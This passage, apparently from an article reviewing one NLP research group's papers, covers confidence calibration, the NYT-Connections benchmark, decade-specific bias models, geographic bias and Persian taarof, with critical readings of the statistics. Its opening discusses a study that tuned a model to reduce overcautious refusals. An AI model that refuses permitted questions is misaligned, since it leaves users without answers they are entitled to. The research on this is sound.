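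The number of answers rose by between 9% and 191%. Morabito and colleagues also write that the tuning maintained or improved performance, but performance on BBQ fell by 12%, a statistically significant drop by their own test. Whether more answers are an improvement depends on what the model is used for. They argue, reasonably, that a model that keeps refusing is of limited use in practice, but they tuned only one model and do not show that its answers to real users became fairer.

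The paper won a Social Impact Paper Award at EMNLP 2024, a major NLP conference. The conference received more than 6,000 submissions, according to Brock University, and gave the same award to two other papers.

### Stated and internal confidence

Another paper from 2024 asked whether a model's claim to be certain means anything. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, compared what models said about their certainty with the probabilities they had computed. Abhishek Kumar was at Brock, and Kabbara and Emami were co-authors again. For a multiple-choice question, they defined internal confidence as:

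probability of the chosen option / sum of the probabilities of all the options

They then showed the model the question, the options and its answer, and asked how certain it was on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The prompt attributed the answer to "a language model" in case the model favoured an answer it recognised as its own.

The team measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures put the answers in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 on five sets of questions and averaged 0.42. An early version of GPT-3 and two small open models were close to 0, and the open models sometimes failed to pick a step on the scale.

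With a correlation of 0.42, GPT-4's stated certainty could differ widely from its internal confidence. When asked where you met your best friend since kindergarten, it chose "school" with an internal confidence of 0.99 and then rated the answer "not certain". Its stated certainty was still somewhat useful, because answers it rated "very certain" were more often correct.

### Connections puzzles and newer models

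*NYT-Connections* (Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami, 2024) turned a daily word game from the New York Times into a benchmark. It won the prize for best dataset at COLING 2025 in Abu Dhabi.

The player must sort 16 words into four groups of four. In one puzzle, "Normal", "Dry", "Combination" and "Oily" are types of skin, but "Normal" also seems to belong with "Standard" and "Benchmark". A player who puts it there has only three skin types left and cannot finish. The authors wanted a task that would punish the fast, intuitive thinking psychologists call System 1 and reward the slower, more deliberate System 2.

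They collected all 358 puzzles from the game's first year and tested six models on 100 of medium difficulty. In the first setting, players had one try to get the whole puzzle right. In the other two, players could try again up to four times and scored a quarter of the points for each correct group. In one of these, they also learned when a group was one word off.

| Player | One try | Retries, no hints | Retries with hints |
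|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.0% | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 45.0% | 33.75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.0% | 36.75% | 40.25% |
| Word-similarity program | 1.0% | 13.25% | 13.25% |
| People | 39.3% | 56.0% | 60.7% |

The paper's main result, that GPT-4 fell nearly 30% short of people, refers to the 28-point gap in the last column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that column, trailed people by 20 points. With one try, even Claude trailed by 28 points.

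The authors designed the word-similarity program to imitate a player's first hunch. It gives each possible group of four a score S = G − P, where G measures how close the four words are in meaning and P measures how close they are to the remaining words. It then picks the combination of groups with the highest total score. It almost never solved a whole puzzle on the first try, but random guessing would do so only once in about 2.6 million attempts.

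Only three people took part, and each played 25 puzzles in each of the settings with retries. That is enough to show a wide gap between people and models, but too little to support the authors' claim that hints helped people, which rests on a difference of less than five points. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues also found a wide gap in a separate study. The best model they tested fully solved 18% of more than 400 games and did worse than both novice and expert players, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Finds NYT Connections Game Defeats Best AI Models* (2024).

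Loredo Lopez and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It did not help consistently, and on harder puzzles a plain request often worked better. They took this as evidence of a fundamental limitation in the models' reasoning.

Developers then began to train models to reason at length before answering, and within a year such models had nearly mastered Connections. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives the best of them a nearly perfect score on the game. In June 2026, a newsletter, The Aggregate Digest (2026), listed a score of 92.7% for GLM-5.2 on another Connections test.

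Newer models' training data may have included some of the old puzzles and their answers, a risk the Brock team had tried to limit by adding new puzzles every month. But newer models have also improved on a related kind of puzzle in Dutch. In *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-4o scored 56.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% with its reasoning at the maximum setting. Reasoning made a large difference to the GPT-5.6 models' scores, which supports the Brock team's view that deliberation helps in solving word puzzles, even though prompting alone had not made the 2024 models deliberate.

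## Public statements, studies of culture, and the move to Emory, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Emami said that language models mirror the biases people put on the web. He was also worried about output that discriminates by race, gender, age or politics. AI has such wide coverage, he told Brock University, that "we don't really know what it's about to say and that uncertainty scares us".

By autumn 2024 he was also describing the mirror as a research tool. His public talk, *In Search of Truth*, was scheduled for November 1 at the performing arts centre in St. Catharines. About three weeks earlier, in Brock News' *Learn how AI is shaping reality at public talk* (2024), he said of questioning a language model that "while we think we're probing a machine, we're actually probing society". He called the models a "lens into present and past perceptions and attitudes" and said their output is sometimes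 "glaringly problematic" and sometimes "impressively insightful". His team was looking for ways to use them for society's benefit while examining their limitations and potential risks, which he did not list. None of these statements is about AI regulation, loss of control or extinction.

A model trained on the web reflects many periods at once, so it is poorly suited to studying any one of them. Emami's students at Brock tried to address this by controlling which texts the model was trained on last.

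### Seven decades of bestsellers

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each model on novels from a single decade in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. They took titles from the Publishers Weekly bestseller lists for 1950 to 2019, kept those they could get online, and added more for the 1950s and 2010s from the New York Times lists. This gave them 593 novels, including 64 for the 1950s and 97 for the 1990s. The 1950s set includes *The Catcher in the Rye* and *From Here to Eternity*.

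They used three models, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, and made seven versions of each, one per decade. They cut the novels into long passages and trained each model to complete text that broke off partway. In an example from *Lord of the Flies*, Ralph weeps for the end of innocence, and the model has to supply the rest of the sentence, about Piggy's fall.

The team then gave each version unfinished sentences that call for an unspecified person. One begins "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". In another, the narrator goes out to work while the house "is cleaned and maintained by" somebody. The team avoided direct questions, such as whether men or women are better suited to childcare, because these might trigger the caution that developers train into models. Each version completed each sentence 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by group. It sorted 46 of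 50 correctly in a check.

These are some of the results for Llama 3. The rows do not add up to 100% because they come from four different sentences, and many completions named no group.

| Novels from | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man | Woman's partner is a woman | Vandal linked to Islam | Mathematician is Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 2% | 22% | 28% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 0% | 34% | 26% |
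| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 0% | 18% | 28% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 0% | 36% | 22% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 6% | 26% | 28% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 10% | 38% | 14% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 12% | 48% | 6% |

The paper's best-known result, that women in leadership roles rose from 8% to 22%, comes from the first column. It is based on one sentence and one model, and the percentages represent 4 of 50 completions in the 1950s version and 11 of 50 in the 2010s version. The difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09). The evidence for a real trend is somewhat stronger among only the completions that named a man or a woman, where women's share rose from 4 of 34 to 11 of 32. Madhusudan and colleagues report similar trends in the other two models.

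The links they draw to particular events are weaker. They connect the 1990s rise in women CEOs, from 4% to 12%, with third-wave feminism, but that is a change from two completions to six. They attribute the rise in references to Islam in the 2000s to attitudes after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the figure was already 36% for the 1980s version, almost the same as the 38% for the 2000s. They acknowledge that they cannot establish causes.

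### How much came from the books

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the books rather than from the models' design or earlier training. As one check, they asked the models to describe a typical day in a big city in the 1950s and counted the names of people, places and organisations that also occur in the 1950s novels. For Llama 3, the overlap rose from 0.4% before fine-tuning to 23% after. The model had clearly absorbed names from the novels, but it could have done so without absorbing their attitudes.

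They also argue that different models came to share the same biases after being trained on the same books. Averaged over the decades, all three made the nurse a woman in about 70% of completions. But that stereotype is common in all kinds of English text, so the models might well have shared it without the novels. Their results differed much more for the CEO, who was a woman in 10% of Llama's completions, 22% of Mixtral's and 26% of Gemini's. That 16-point spread is wider than the 14-point rise over seven decades in Llama, so the underlying model evidently still matters a good deal.

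Comparing decades within a single model is a better test, since only the books differ. But the study lacks an estimate of how much the answers would vary by chance, which the team could have got by shuffling the novels among the decades and fine-tuning again.

Another difficulty with the 1950s figure for CEOs is that the word "CEO" does not appear in the 1950s novels. Madhusudan and colleagues discovered this when they compared their method with an older one by Nikhil Garg and colleagues at Stanford. The older method uses word embeddings, which turn each word in a collection of text into a vector, as Stanford News (2018) explains. Researchers can then measure whether "nurse" lies closer to words for women or to words for men. A word that is not in the text has no vector, so the method gives no result for it.

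Madhusudan and colleagues count it as an advantage that their models answer anyway. But Llama may have generalised from the way the novels portray bosses, or it may have fallen back on much later text from its pretraining. Either way, the 8% is not a count of women who run companies in 1950s fiction. Another reason for caution is that the 1950s version made the mathematician Black more often than white (28% against 20%), which is hard to believe of bestsellers from that decade, most of them by white authors.

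The older method also has problems. On the 1950s novels, it placed "murderer" closer to women than to men, perhaps because women in crime fiction are often the victims. The fine-tuned models mostly made the murderer a man, which surely matches the novels better.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would describe English-language fiction that sold well, not what people at the time believed. Madhusudan and colleagues present the method as a way to generate hypotheses for historians and literary scholars. That seems the right use, since anyone who doubts a result can check it by reading the novels.

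### Emory and a game of Twenty Questions

The "Time Capsules" paper, from February 2025, lists all its authors at Brock. By August, Emami had moved to Emory University. A paper dated a week before the university's August 14 orientation for new faculty gives Emory as his affiliation.

In *The World According to LLMs*, Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for geographic bias by having models play Twenty Questions, without asking them anything about geography. One copy of a model knew the answer and replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", while a second copy asked the questions. To find the Eiffel Tower, Gemini asked in turn whether it was living, a historical monument, in Europe and in France, and then named it. The guesser had 20 turns in the standard game and up to 150 in a longer version.

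The team tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on the ten most popular people and the ten most popular things, such as foods and landmarks, from each of 172 countries. Within 20 turns, Gemini identified 30.9% of the people from the Global North (23 richer countries) and 10.2% of those from the other 149. The other two models also identified more of the people from the Global North, with 20.9% compared with 7.5% for one and 21.7% compared with 4.7% for the other.

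Lalai and colleagues tested whether fame might explain much of this, since the ten best-known people from a small country are usually less widely known than the ten best-known Americans. They related success to views of each person's Wikipedia page. In the 20-turn game, the odds of success rose by a factor of only 1.002 to 1.003, and they concluded that popularity makes little difference.

However, that factor is for a 1% increase in page views, and the effect compounds. With the higher figure, the effect of multiplying the views by some number n is:

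change in the odds = n^β, where β = ln(1.003) / 0.01 ≈ 0.3

A person with ten times the views therefore has about twice the odds of being found, and one with a hundred times the views has about four times the odds. The team writes that the gap persists after controlling for popularity, but its regressions relate popularity to success without comparing equally famous people from different regions.

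The results by continent, which use the 100 most viewed people from each, also show no consistent Western advantage. Averaged over the three models, the success rate in 20 turns was 45.0% for North Americans, 43.8% for Europeans and 26.5% for Asians. The lowest figure, 20.8%, was for Australia, which is rich and Western but has a small population. With up to 150 turns, the models did slightly better on Africans (77.8%) than on Europeans (76.8%), though they needed about eight more turns on average. For foods, landmarks and other things, African items had the highest success rate in both versions of the game.

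In the long game, Gemini appears to do better on people from the South (83.9%) than on those from the North (71.6%), which contradicts the authors' summary. One of these figures is probably a misprint. Weighted by the number of countries, they imply that Gemini found about 82% of people overall, but the paper's split of the same countries into West and East implies about 72%.

Playing in a region's language did not help the models identify items from that region. Gemini identified 53% of the Asian items when it played in English, 15% in Hindi and 11% in Mandarin.

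### Persian politeness

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The offer is taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. The passenger is expected to insist on paying, not to thank the driver and leave.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models know this. The first two authors were at Brock and Emami was by then at Emory, but PC Gamer called it simply a Brock paper.

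They wrote role-play scenes based on academic and cultural sources on taarof, used GPT-4 to produce variations, and had five native Persian speakers review them. In 70% of the resulting 450 scenes, an Iranian would expect taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee brings traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the boss, who should accept. The model being tested plays one character and writes a reply. GPT-4 then judges whether the reply meets an expectation the researchers wrote in advance. GPT-4's judgments agreed with human judgments in 94% of a sample of 50.

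The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people, 11 in each group.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 81.8% | 90.9% |

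The models did well in the right-hand column and badly in the left, roughly as a model would if it always took people at their word. The high scores therefore do not mean that the models could tell the two kinds of scene apart. The non-Iranians had the same trouble. When a host in one scene pressed chocolate on a guest who had already declined, saying, "I won't take no for an answer," one participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

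An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Iranian expectations in situations that called for taarof.

The models scored higher when the team translated the scenes into Persian. GPT-4o gained 33 points, and DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, above the heritage speakers' score on the English versions. Dorna, which had the extra Persian training, gained only 11 points. A good part of the models' failure in English therefore came from not using what they had learned.

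Some of the correct replies were given for bad reasons. In one restaurant scene, a woman offers to pay and her friend should insist on paying instead. GPT-4o, playing the friend, did insist, but explained that it is customary "for the man to cover the meal". The prompt didn't say the friend was a man, and the rule in this scene applies to both sexes. In 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in the other person's gender, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men. Gohari Sadr and colleagues leave open whether the models distort Iranian customs or reflect a real difference in how Iranians treat men and women.

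Finally, the team tried to teach taarof to Llama 3, using 345 scenes for training and 105 for testing. On the test scenes that called for taarof, the model initially scored 37.2%. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised the score to 57.6%, and conventional fine-tuning on good replies did only slightly better, at 59.0%. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, did best, at 79.5%, close to the score of native speakers.

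The model also improved slightly on the scenes where taarof is out of place, from 17 right out of 27 to 19, which suggests that it didn't reach its score just by learning to refuse every offer. However, the training and test scenes covered the same 12 topics, and GPT-4 both wrote some of the training replies and graded the results. Each test also called for only a single reply, whereas real taarof goes back and forth and requires knowing when to stop refusing.
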